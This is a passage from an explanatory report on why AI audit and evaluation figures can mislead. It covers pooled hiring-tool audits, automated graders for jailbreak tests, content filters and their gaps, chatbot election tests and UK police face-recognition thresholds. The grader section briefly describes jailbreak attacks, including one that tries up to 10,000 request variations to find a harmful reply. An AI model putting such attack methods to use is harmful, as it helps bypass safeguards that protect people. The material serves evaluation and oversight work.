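| Finance | 300 (60%) | 200 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Both together | 550 of 1,000 (55%) | 550 of 1,000 (55%) | 1.00 |

The vendor can truthfully report a perfect impact ratio of 1.00. Yet both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, with z above 6 in each case. The tool disadvantages group A in the warehouse and group B in finance, and a rejected finance applicant gains nothing from the group's good results in the warehouse. (With only 10 applicants per group, the finance gap would give a z of 0.9 and no finding, so small jobs can pass for lack of data.)

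Pooling can also make a fair tool look unfair. A tool might recommend 80% of warehouse applicants and 20% of finance applicants, whatever their group. If 80 of 100 people in group A apply to the warehouse, 80 of 100 in group B apply to finance, and the rest of each group apply to the other job, the pooled rates are 68% for A and 32% for B, a ratio of 0.47. Vendors therefore have their own reason to want separate figures for each job.

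Bommasani and colleagues found the first pattern in real data. They obtained records of 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Their agreement gave pymetrics no veto over the findings. The models scored every applicant between 0 and 1 and recommended those above 0.5, an average of 58.2% of applicants per position. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier published pooled figures and found no differences large enough to prompt scrutiny. An audit that pymetrics funded had also found that seven of the company's models were constrained to avoid adverse impact.

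In the new study, every racial group passes the four-fifths rule when the figures for all positions are pooled. The researchers got a different result when they separately tested each position with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions analysed | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to them |
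|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic/Latino | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

About one position in ten showed adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants to the affected positions at the rate of the most-selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have advanced. In an interview for *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, compared the pattern to a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs.

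Testing hundreds of positions will turn up some large gaps by chance, so the researchers adjusted the counts in the table with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which tightens the significance threshold so that no more than about 5% of the flagged positions should be false alarms. Without the correction, 136 of the 772 positions (17.6%) showed adverse impact on Black applicants. The corrected figure is the better guide to how common the problem is, but an employer that checks a single vacancy of its own has run only one test and has no reason to correct for other employers' tests. The researchers add that the uncorrected results may matter just as much in enforcement, because the EEOC can choose which employers to investigate.

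"Impact ratio" can refer to two averages of these data. Dividing the pooled rates gives 0.90 for Black applicants, but averaging the ratios of individual positions gives 0.84. The average of ratios is lower partly because it compares each group with whichever group did best in that position. That isn't always the same group, so even white applicants average 0.96 on this measure.

A result can pass the four-fifths rule even when there is a real difference between groups. The pooled gap between white and Black applicants is 5.8 percentage points, and with roughly 155,000 applications from Black applicants in the data, luck cannot plausibly explain it. The result passes only because the ratio of the two groups' selection rates, 0.90, is above the rule's threshold of 0.8. Describing this result as "no adverse impact" is defensible, but claiming "no difference between groups" would be false.

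Finer groupings can reveal more adverse impact. Grouping the positions by occupation still hid it everywhere except in architecture and engineering. Analyzed by gender alone, fewer than 2% of positions showed adverse impact on women. But when the researchers combined gender and race, they found that 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women.

The study's main weakness is missing data. Race is unknown for 59.83% of applicants, and fewer than half of the 1,746 positions had enough data for a result on Black applicants. The researchers expect that they undercounted the total adverse impact, which seems right for the number of people affected. The percentages could be too high or too low, since people who state their race may differ from those who don't. More than half of the applicants also have no recorded country, and only 16% are known to be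 in the United States, so the study applies an American standard to a global pool.

Adverse impact is not proof of unlawful discrimination, though it can be enough to start an investigation. The researchers could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well. They also did not see whom the employers hired, and screening by games may differ from screening by résumé. These limits do not justify pooling results across jobs, because US guidelines assess hiring job by job. Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to assess each job separately too, and note that New York City's guidance on its audit law appears to merge data from different positions and employers.

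The researchers then changed the unit of analysis again, from the position to the person. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if each decision were independent, about 3% of people would be rejected all four times. The researchers' own baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, was also below the observed rate of total rejection for every number of applications. By contrast, when they examined an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms, total rejection was about as common as independent decisions would predict.

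Part of the reason is that pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, and 42 of its models served positions at more than one company. To check whether people were applying for the wrong jobs, the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. An applicant who applied only to positions similar to those they had already tried would still need 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. Nobody measured the applicants' ability, so some repeated rejections may be deserved. But an employer that audits only its own vacancies would not see this pattern.

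### People and models as graders

A hiring system's output is already a yes or a no, but text has to be graded. In large tests the grader is usually another model, and two graders can produce quite different results for the same system.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) measured the grader's effect on results by scoring the same outputs with different graders. The researchers sent 520 harmful requests to each of two older open models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, using a known attack that adds a computer-generated string to the request. One researcher labelled all 1,040 replies by hand and judged the attack successful for 4.2% of Llama-2's replies and 5.0% of Llama-3's. Eight automated graders from the research literature gave figures between 1.9% and 7.7%.

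Two of the graders would have led to opposite conclusions about which model was more vulnerable. Llama-2 was more vulnerable according to the HarmBench classifier (4.4% against 1.9%), though the gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Llama-3 was more vulnerable according to OpenAI's moderation tool (7.7% against 3.5%). The models hardly differed according to the human labels.

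Graders sometimes disagree because they define harm differently. When asked for fake news, Llama-3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two graders flagged it for violence, and two others treated it as parody. Other disagreements come from mistakes. OpenAI's tool checked only the reply, not the request, and flagged dozens of refusals, mostly because they mentioned bombs or weapons. Scoring rules also affect the results. One grader rated replies from 1 to 5, and the measured failure rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or higher counted as harmful but 1.3% if only a 5 did.

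Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 papers on this kind of testing. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Many used the definition that came with an existing dataset or grader, so readers often can't tell what the failure rate measures.

Simple agreement with a human grader is the same measure as accuracy, so it is also misleading when failures are rare. OpenAI's tool agreed with the human on 92% of the 1,040 replies, but the human found only 48 harmful ones, so a grader that passed everything would have agreed on 95%. The tool caught 13 of the 48 and wrongly flagged 45 others. The 35 harmful replies it missed nearly offset those 45, so its overall failure rate of 5.6% was close to the human's 4.6%, even though most of the replies it flagged were ones the human had passed.

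Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two graders would reach by chance if each kept its own overall rate of flagging:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. OpenAI's tool scored 0.21. The best of the eight, a model that was given written criteria and answered yes or no, scored 0.81.

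*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports worse results. It compared four automated graders with 6,642 human labels on replies to harmful requests, most of them sent with some form of attack, and found that the graders did only slightly better than chance. However, the humans labeled only replies that another automated grader had already flagged as harmful, which left out the many obvious refusals that any grader gets right. In Wan and colleagues' data, all eight graders agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, and the 112 on which they disagreed included 39 of the 48 harmful ones. Together, the two studies indicate that automated graders are reliable on easy cases and much less so on hard ones, which include most of the real failures.

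Some attacks make grader errors more likely to distort the result. One method in *A Coin Flip for Safety* tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the reply that a grader rates most harmful. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, 10,000 harmless replies will produce about ten false alarms, and the tester will record a successful attack even though the attack failed.

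Human graders disagree too. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts labelled the same 270 replies and reached a kappa of 0.69. Written instructions do not fully solve this, because they differ between studies. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* could count a reply as harmful if it tried to comply, even if the steps it gave would never work. Wan and colleagues applied a similar rule to weapons and hacking, but counted fake news as harmful only if someone might plausibly believe it.

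The same 2025 paper understates its automated grader's error rates by using the wrong denominator. It reports a false-negative rate of 9.6% and explains that the grader misses one violation in ten, but that figure is 26 missed violations divided by all 270 replies, including the safe ones. The paper's other figures imply that about 195 replies were unsafe, so the grader missed about 13% of them. The false-positive rate is also calculated over all replies, and it rises from 3.7% to about 13% when calculated over the safe replies alone.

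*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports its grader check more carefully. The researchers took 100 replies that the grader had called unsafe and 100 that it had called safe. Two people labelled the replies without seeing the grader's verdicts or which model had written each one. The grader agreed with them on 93% of the replies, and in 13 of the 14 disagreements it had passed an unsafe reply as safe. The paper calls its published rates of harmful replies "mild under-estimates", but that may understate the error. If 13% of the replies that the grader passes are really unsafe, a model with a reported rate of 10% has a true rate of about 22%. Readers can calculate this only because the paper reports the direction of the errors and how the researchers chose the sample.

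Once the grader's error rates are known, a tester can correct the published figure. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that epidemiologists have used since the 1970s for imperfect medical tests. In terms of failures, it is

$$\text{true failure rate} = \frac{\text{reported rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the grader's own true-positive and false-positive rates at spotting failures. The simplest grader in Wan and colleagues' study looked only for refusal phrases and counted any reply without one as harmful. It caught 41 of the 48 harmful replies (85.4%), wrongly flagged 27 of the 992 others (2.7%), and so reported a failure rate of 6.5%. The formula brings this back to the human figure of 4.6%. Here it has to, because the error rates come from the same replies. In practice, people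 label a sample, and the tester applies the error rates from that sample to the full test.

When failures are rare, the corrected figure is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. If that rate had been 1.7% in the sample instead of 2.7%, the corrected figure would have been 5.8%. A published margin of error therefore has to include the uncertainty in the human-labelled sample as well as in the test. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, intervals that ignored grader error almost never contained the true value, while their own intervals did about 95% of the time.

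With a fixed budget for human labels, the corrected result can also be less precise than the human results alone. This was true for all seven automated graders that Lee and colleagues tried on one benchmark, though not on an easier one. By their formula, even a grader that is right 95% of the time on both good and bad replies improves precision only if the true failure rate is between about 6% and 94%. Many safety claims concern failure rates well below 6%.

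*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) points out that running more test cases does not correct a grader's consistent errors. How those errors affect a comparison depends on whether the grader's error rates are the same for both systems. In the paper's example, a grader correctly identifies 90% of one kind of reply and 95% of the other. If those rates hold for both systems, the measured difference shrinks to 85% of the true one, but the better system still ranks higher. If they don't, the results can show a difference that doesn't exist or hide one that does.

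OpenAI's moderation tool wrongly flagged about 2% of Llama-2's acceptable replies and 7% of Llama-3's. A tester who measured the tool's error rates on Llama-2 and used them to correct Llama-3's result would still have concluded that Llama-3 was less safe. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes more generally that a grader's error rates cannot be carried over from one system to another without further assumptions. A vendor that validated its grader on last year's product therefore needs to validate it again on this year's.

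A useful report of grader error gives the written definition of a failure and the grader's exact version, instructions and cut-off. For each system tested, it lists how many replies of each kind the grader got right and wrong. Wan and colleagues also suggest repeating a comparison with a second grader to see whether the conclusion holds.

All of these checks assume the human labels are correct. If the labels are wrong, the grader's measured error rates measure only its agreement with the labeller, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains, and the error carries over into the corrected figure. Wan and colleagues found that someone with programming experience could tell whether a piece of code would work, but might not be able to tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country's history was false. If a labeller accepts an invented claim as true, a grader that correctly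 marks it false will be counted as wrong.

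## Filters in the data, the test and the product

A grader can only score the replies it receives, and vendors remove material both before and after grading. They take images or text out of the training data, awkward cases out of the test, harmful answers out of the running product, and some results out of what customers see. They usually have a good reason, but each removal can change a published figure in a way that readers can't detect from the figure alone. A filter that was on during the vendor's test may also be off in the version the buyer gets.

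### Filters on training data

DALL·E 2, which OpenAI released in 2022, generates pictures from written descriptions. It learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. To prevent it from producing violent or sexual pictures, OpenAI trained classifiers to recognise such images and removed them from the data before training. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that OpenAI preferred to remove too many images rather than too few because engineers can always teach a model more later, but it is much harder to make one forget.

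To check the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier image model, one on the filtered images and one on the full unfiltered set. The filtered version produced less explicit material, as intended, but the mix of men and women in its images also changed. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more men than women, and the filtered version produced almost only men.

OpenAI suspected two causes. Images on the internet may show women in sexualised settings more often than men, and the classifiers may have labelled too many pictures of women as sexual. Either would make the filter remove more images of women than of men. This fits the change in the captions, where the word "woman" appeared 14% less often after filtering and "man" 6% less often.

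Those percentages are a poor guide to what happened to the pictures of executives. If the two words had been equally common at first, filtering would have left 86 mentions of "woman" for every 94 of "man", so women's share would have fallen from 50% to about 48%. Few buyers who saw that change would expect the model to draw hardly any female executives, so anyone who wants pictures of workplaces has to test the model on them.

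OpenAI corrected the imbalance by making some of the remaining images count for more. In its own illustration, a collection is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs. Dogs now make up only a third of the collection, but if each remaining dog counts twice in training, the balance returns. Nobody can list every feature that matters in hundreds of millions of real images, so OpenAI trained another classifier to estimate whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection:

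$$\text{weight} = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid \text{image})}{P(\text{filtered} \mid \text{image})}$$

An image with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered collection gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were each within about 1% of their original values. Weighting cannot restore a kind of image that the filter has removed completely.

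The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images broke no rule. OpenAI later made its filters less selective. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, this enlarged the training data and reduced the model's bias against generating women. The card also lists safeguards outside the image model, such as ChatGPT's refusals on sensitive topics. A model trained on more explicit material probably depends more on such safeguards, so a buyer should check whether the model comes with them.

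Some training filters do very little harm to a model's output. Earlier versions of DALL·E 2 sometimes reproduced training images, so OpenAI removed near-duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the data. It worried that this would hurt the model, but people who compared the results slightly preferred the version trained without the duplicates. OpenAI learned this by training one model with the filter and another without it, which few outsiders could afford to do.

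A vendor can document a training filter by reporting its error rates and how many items it removed for each group that a fairness claim covers. An outsider can't work out those counts from the finished model. Computing time is a poor reason to omit them, since OpenAI's keyword counts took only a few minutes on its cluster.

### Cases left out of the test

Suppose a vendor runs 1,000 test cases and finds 40 failures. It then drops 100 of the cases as "malformed", including 30 of the failures.

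| | Tests | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,000 | 40 | 4.0% |
| Dropped as malformed | 100 | 30 | 30.0% |
| Kept | 900 | 10 | 1.1% |

The vendor publishes the 1.1% failure rate, but the buyer also needs the middle row. If malformed cases were no harder than the others, about 4 of the 100 would have been failures. Since 30 were, either malformed inputs make the system fail more often, or someone chose the exclusions after looking at the results. Real users paste broken text, upload crooked scans and send half-finished sentences, so even if the exclusions were honest, a buyer whose customers do this often will see a failure rate well above 1.1%.

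Other exclusions are justified. If the testing software crashed before a request reached the system, that case provides no evidence about the system. The tester can still show how much the exclusions could affect the result. Suppose 10 of the 900 remaining cases failed and nobody knows how the 100 dropped cases would have turned out. The failure rate among all 1,000 then lies between 1% and 11%, so the test does not establish a vendor's claim that the rate is below 2%.

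*A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement*, TAIRC's guide to the evidence public agencies should have before they buy, lists "known exclusions" and adverse results among the things a test record should preserve. For exclusions, the most useful details are the reason for each removal, the number of failures among the removed cases, and whether the tester wrote the exclusion rule before seeing any results. Wong and colleagues handled exclusions well in their sepsis study. They left out many early cases on the vendor's advice but reported how many, so readers can allow for the omission.

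### Filters in the running product

Many products check what a model has written before the user sees it, and block whatever looks harmful. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 4% of harmful requests, and an output filter stops 90% of those answers. Users then receive a harmful answer to 0.4% of harmful requests:

$$0.04 \times (1 - 0.90) = 0.004$$

The vendor can truthfully advertise 0.4%, but the rate is still 4% wherever the filter is off. If 10% of harmful requests arrive through an unfiltered route, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 4%, or 0.76%. That is almost double the advertised rate, and more than half of the harmful answers come from the unfiltered requests.

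The calculation also assumes that the vendor measured the filter's 90% catch rate on this model's own harmful answers. A filter that catches 90% of the crude examples in a public test set may catch a smaller share of the subtler harmful answers that a well-trained model still gives.

A company may not notice that its own filter is off. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. For eleven months, the company's filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback on its models. Logging was also off, so the normal review process had nothing to review. Anthropic later went through the transcripts and flagged 1,197 as high-risk, all but 62 of which came from its own teams or deliberate safety testing. An auditor who tested only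 the public app would have missed the gap. To find it, someone would have had to compare the number of requests received through each route into the model with the number the filter checked.

### Chatbots and the 2026 midterms

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, two groups of researchers tested how well AI products answer voters' questions. Both had trouble matching what they tested to what voters would see. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, is based on 2,400 answers collected in June from six companies' models. The three researchers chose the models that each company offers consumers for free and switched on web search, but they reached five of the six companies' models through developer interfaces, which other companies' software uses to send requests to a model.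 They warn that these interfaces may lack the consumer products' instructions, filters and election safeguards. Meta offered no comparable interface, so they typed the questions into its chatbot by hand, and they caution against comparing Meta's results directly with the others.

Anthropic, for example, adds election safeguards to its own website, Claude.ai. The company said in April that every conversation there includes standing instructions on political neutrality. Questions about registration or polling places also bring up a banner that points to TurboVote, a nonpartisan source of voting information.

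It's less clear that these safeguards would have improved Claude's score. Neutrality instructions don't correct a wrong deadline, and a banner doesn't change the answer's text, so a grader who reads only the text would give the same mark. Web search probably matters more. In Anthropic's own test of more than 600 prompts about the midterms, Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95%. When search is off, the model has to rely on its training data, which may be out of date.

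Some buyers will care more about the developer interface than about Claude.ai. A company building its own voter information service on Claude would use that interface, so the researchers' results would be more useful to it than a test of Claude.ai.

Across the six models, 71% of the English answers to ordinary voter questions were accurate and complete, and 12% were wrong or outdated. Most of the rest were correct but unclear or missing something a voter would need. The study's headline figure of 29% counts these answers as well as the wrong ones, and so does its figure of 36% for Sonnet 4.6. Reading either as an error rate overstates how often the models were wrong. The study covered ten states, chosen partly because their election rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so its error rates are probably higher than a national sample would give.

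Products can also change during a test. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports that this happened with the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results. In late January 2026, Google's answers to election questions averaged about 225 words. From about 2 February, many were nine words and a list of links. The written summaries returned on a few days and then disappeared again. Spot checks suggested that other topics still got summaries throughout.

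States United found no factual errors in Google's answers in that round of testing, whereas 6.9% had contained errors the previous autumn. But 79 of the answers came from a browser profile that received only lists of links, which contain no claims that could be wrong. ChatGPT's error rate also fell to zero, from 8.2%, without any such change, so Google's summaries may well have improved too. The new format gave voters less guidance. Before the change, 55.6% of Google's summaries mentioned the state's official election website. None of the lists came with such advice, although the average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6.

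On 20 October, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that voting information from Democracy Works, the organisation behind TurboVote, was live inside ChatGPT. A result from early October therefore describes a different product from the one voters used in the last days before the election.

### Matching the test to the purchase

The product a buyer receives may differ from the one the vendor tested. TAIRC points out that a reseller may add moderation, a contractor may add search or ranking, and the buyer may add its own documents and instructions. Each addition can change how the product behaves. For example, an extra filter may reduce harmful answers but also block more harmless ones, so the vendor's figures could overstate how often the buyer's product gives harmful answers and understate how often it blocks harmless ones.

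TAIRC recommends a dated configuration record that links the vendor's general documents to the exact service under evaluation. For each filter, the record could list its version and threshold, whether it checks inputs or outputs, which routes into the model it covers and who can switch it off. Changing a filter can invalidate earlier tests even when the product keeps its name, so the contract should also require the vendor to announce such changes.

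Some vendors will refuse to describe their filters in detail, for fear of helping attackers. A buyer can then ask for two results from the same test, one with the filters on and one with them off. Anthropic has published such a comparison, in general terms, for influence campaigns. If the results are 0.4% with the filters on and 4% with them off, the buyer knows how much the result depends on the filters without knowing how they work. If the vendor can supply only the 0.4%, the buyer should at least ask whether the filters will run on the buyer's account.

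### Results that customers never see

Turnitin sells software that schools and universities use to check students' work, including a tool that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. The tool scores each sentence between 0 and 1 and labels those above a threshold as AI. The document's overall score is the percentage of sentences labeled as AI. If that percentage is between 1 and 19, the teacher sees an asterisk instead of a number and no highlighted passages, according to Turnitin's *Why is the AI Writing Detection report score showing as *%?*.

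The company has a good reason for this rule. Its tests found more false positives at low scores, according to Turnitin's *Using the AI Writing Report*, and a teacher who saw "12%" might accuse a student on weak evidence. (Reports from before 8 July 2024 may still show the low numbers.)

But Turnitin's accuracy claim uses the same cut-off. The company says that it aims to keep its false-positive rate under 1% "for documents with over 20% of AI writing", and explains that it might wrongly flag one in 100 fully human-written documents. A fully human-written document contains no AI writing, so the 20% presumably refers to the tool's score. In that case, a human-written essay that scores 15% does not count as a false positive.

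In an invented example, 10,000 students write their essays without AI. The tool gives 80 of them a score of 20% or more, which it displays, and another 500 a score between 1% and 19%, which it replaces with an asterisk. The false-positive rate is 0.8% if only displayed scores count and 5.8% if all scores above zero count. The first rate is the better guide to how many students will have to explain a score to their teacher, and the second to how well the tool recognises human writing. Some teachers may also treat an asterisk as grounds for suspicion.

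Turnitin checks its false positive rate on more than 700,000 academic papers written before ChatGPT's release, a sensible choice because nobody could have used ChatGPT to write them. A school can run a smaller check by submitting essays it knows were written by people and counting the zeros, asterisks and numbers in the reports. The school will learn how often an asterisk appears, but not whether it stands for 2% or 18%. It should use recent reports, because Turnitin changed the design of its English model in October 2026.

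The percentage also excludes lists, headings, references, tables and code, and the tool needs at least 300 words of prose. If a 2,000-word report contains 400 words of prose and the tool attributes half of it to AI, the teacher sees a score of about 50%, although the suspect text is a tenth of the report. Turnitin explains this in its guidance, but a teacher who sees only the number could easily misread it.

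Vendors can filter their own test results in the same way, by publishing only the good ones. A teacher who sees an asterisk at least knows that a score exists, whereas a buyer can't tell from a brochure that a test went unpublished. Suppose a product fails 3% of the time, and its vendor runs ten tests of 100 cases each. The chance that at least one test will show a failure rate of 1% or less, by luck alone, is almost nine in ten. If the vendor publishes only that test, the buyer will be badly misinformed even though every number in the brochure is accurate. A list of all planned tests, dated before the first result, would let the buyer see which results are missing. It also helps if testers share their raw results, as de la Fuente and colleagues do by offering researchers every answer and the code they assigned to it.

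### Harmless cases that filters block

A figure such as 0.4% counts only the harmful answers that get through. Suppose the same output filter also blocks 1% of the answers to harmless requests, and the product receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The model gives 40 harmful answers, and the filter stops 36 of them. It also blocks 9,990 answers to harmless requests, or about 278 for every harmful answer it stops.

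That trade-off may be fair if the 36 answers would have helped someone build a weapon, but it is terrible if they were merely rude. The vendor could improve its 0.4% by blocking more, so a buyer should always ask what share of harmless requests the product blocks or refuses, ideally measured on traffic like the buyer's. Complaints are a poor substitute because many users will rephrase the question or leave. It is better to have people review a random sample of blocked answers and count those the filter should have let through.

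These mistakes may affect some groups more than others, as when OpenAI's filters removed more images of women than of men. Text filters may make more mistakes on writing in a dialect or a second language if their developers trained them mostly on other people's writing. Evaluators can't tell from an overall error rate whether this happens, as the forum filter's figures for two dialects showed. If second-language writers produce a tenth of the essays, a vendor can advertise a false-positive rate "under 1%" for a detector that wrongly flags 5% of their essays and 0.4% of everyone else's.

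In answer to a question about bias against second-language writers, Turnitin says it took them into account when it assembled its sample data. That is a reasonable precaution, but only a separate false-positive rate for these writers would show whether it worked. Turnitin could calculate that rate if it knows which of its 700,000 test papers they wrote.

The voting study provides recent evidence on differences between languages, mainly in the quality of answers. de la Fuente and colleagues found that 55% of the Spanish answers were accurate and complete, compared with 71% of the English ones, and that 18% of the Spanish answers were wrong or outdated, compared with 12% in English. Every model did worse in Spanish. GPT-5.5 dropped 7 percentage points, while Meta's Muse Spark, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each dropped more than 20. But the models refuted false claims about elections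 about equally often in both languages when the researchers asked leading questions based on those claims.

The models handled misinformation about as well in Spanish as in English, but they knew voting rules less well in Spanish. The study doesn't show whether election filters make more mistakes in Spanish, because most of the models ran outside the consumer products and possibly without those filters. It also didn't compare dialects. An auditor could test both by writing the same harmless questions in each language or dialect, putting them to the finished product and comparing how often it blocks each version. A bank whose customers write in Spanish would learn more from a few hundred such pairs of questions than from a much larger test in English.

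## Thresholds and the errors they trade

A filter whose threshold is set to block more harmful answers usually blocks more harmless ones too, because its scores for the two kinds overlap. Whoever sets the threshold therefore chooses which errors the system makes, and often which people they affect.

For example, a simplified face-recognition system might compare two photographs and give the pair a score. Pairs of the same person average 0.90, and their scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05. Pairs of different people average 0.50 in group A and 0.55 in group B, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both groups. The average may be higher in group B because the developers trained the system on fewer faces from that group, so it is worse at telling them apart.

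The false-positive rate is the share of non-matching pairs that score above the threshold:

$$\text{FPR} = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{t - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

$t$ is the threshold, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the non-matching scores, and $\Phi$ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given point. A threshold of 0.75 is 2.5 standard deviations above group A's mean but 2 above group B's, so a larger share of group B's non-matching pairs score above it.

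| Threshold | Missed matches | False positives, group A | False positives, group B | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.13% | 0.62% | 2.28% | 1.7 points | 3.7 |
| 0.85 | 15.9% | 0.023% | 0.135% | 0.11 points | 5.8 |

Raising the threshold sharply cuts false positives in both groups, but the system then misses about one true match in six. The difference between the groups' false positive rates shrinks by 93%, while the ratio between them grows by more than half. A vendor could cite the smaller difference as progress on fairness, a critic could cite the larger ratio as worsening bias, and both figures would be correct. The ratio grows because a bell curve's tail shrinks by a larger proportion with each equal step outward, and any threshold is further out on group A's curve than on group B's.

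For people in group B, the gap is probably the better guide, because their false positives fall from 2,275 to 135 per 100,000 pairs. The ratio describes how the remaining false positives are split between the groups. If both groups supply equal numbers of pairs, group B's share rises from 79% to 85%.

The operator could instead raise the threshold to 0.80 for group B alone, which would give both groups a false-positive rate of 0.62%. But if matching pairs score the same in both groups, the system would then miss 2.3% of group B's true matches and 0.13% of group A's. The operator would also have to sort people by race or sex before each search, which raises legal and practical problems.

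### The software UK police use

UK police can use the Police National Database to search about 19 million photographs taken of people in custody. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, and software made by Cognitec returns the photographs that most resemble it. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, to test this software. The laboratory reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025).

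The laboratory used pictures of 401 people from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. It searched for them in a reference set of about 180,000 photographs, nearly all of them real custody pictures. The set had equal numbers of men and women, and of Asian, Black and White people. It contained another photograph of the same person in 3,513 searches and did not in 3,914.

The true-positive identification rate is the share of searches for people in the database that returned the right person. The false-positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that returned anyone above the threshold, since any candidate returned for them must be wrong.

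Without a threshold, the software put the right photograph first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, or 99.9%. A vendor could truthfully advertise that figure, but the software also returns candidates for people who are not in the database, so its false-positive rate at this setting is 100%. The laboratory therefore measured both rates at five thresholds.

| Threshold | Correct matches, everyone | False positives, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
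|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The real software behaves much like the invented system. As the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the gap in error rates between Black and White subjects shrinks from 39 percentage points to about 5.5, while the ratio between those rates grows from about 4 to more than 100. The ratio at 0.80 is rough because so few searches for White subjects went wrong.

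The figure for Black subjects also hides a large difference between the sexes. At 0.80, the false-positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The rate was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%).

At a threshold of 0.90 the false positives disappear, and so does that form of unequal treatment. But correct matches fall to 91.9% overall, and unevenly across groups, to 97.9% for Asian subjects, 91.3% for White subjects and 86.9% for Black subjects. A buyer who looked only at false positives would call this setting fair. The two errors also harm different people. A missed match may leave a crime unsolved, which harms the victim. The person in the submitted picture loses nothing from a false match, as the laboratory points out, but someone in the database may become a suspect.

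To estimate who those people would be in practice, the laboratory reweighted its results to match the mix of people police arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would then make up 9% of the top false candidates and White men 29%. The laboratory concludes that the mix of people in the submitted pictures can matter more than bias in the algorithm. The mix does matter, since White men made up only 4% of the candidates when every group supplied equal numbers of pictures. But Black women account for only about 1% of the arrests the laboratory used, and White men for 69%. Black women's share of the false candidates is therefore about nine times their share of the arrests, and the mix of pictures can't explain that.

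The test pictures were also of higher quality than most images the police submit. The faces were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, whereas officers often work with footage from security cameras, doorbells and dashcams. The laboratory warns that scores shift with image quality, so a threshold that works well on clear photographs may need adjusting for blurred ones.

### The police raise the threshold and lower it again

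Police chiefs learned about the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. According to internal documents described by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered forces to use a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the differences between groups. The share of searches that produced a possible match also dropped, from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the month after making it.

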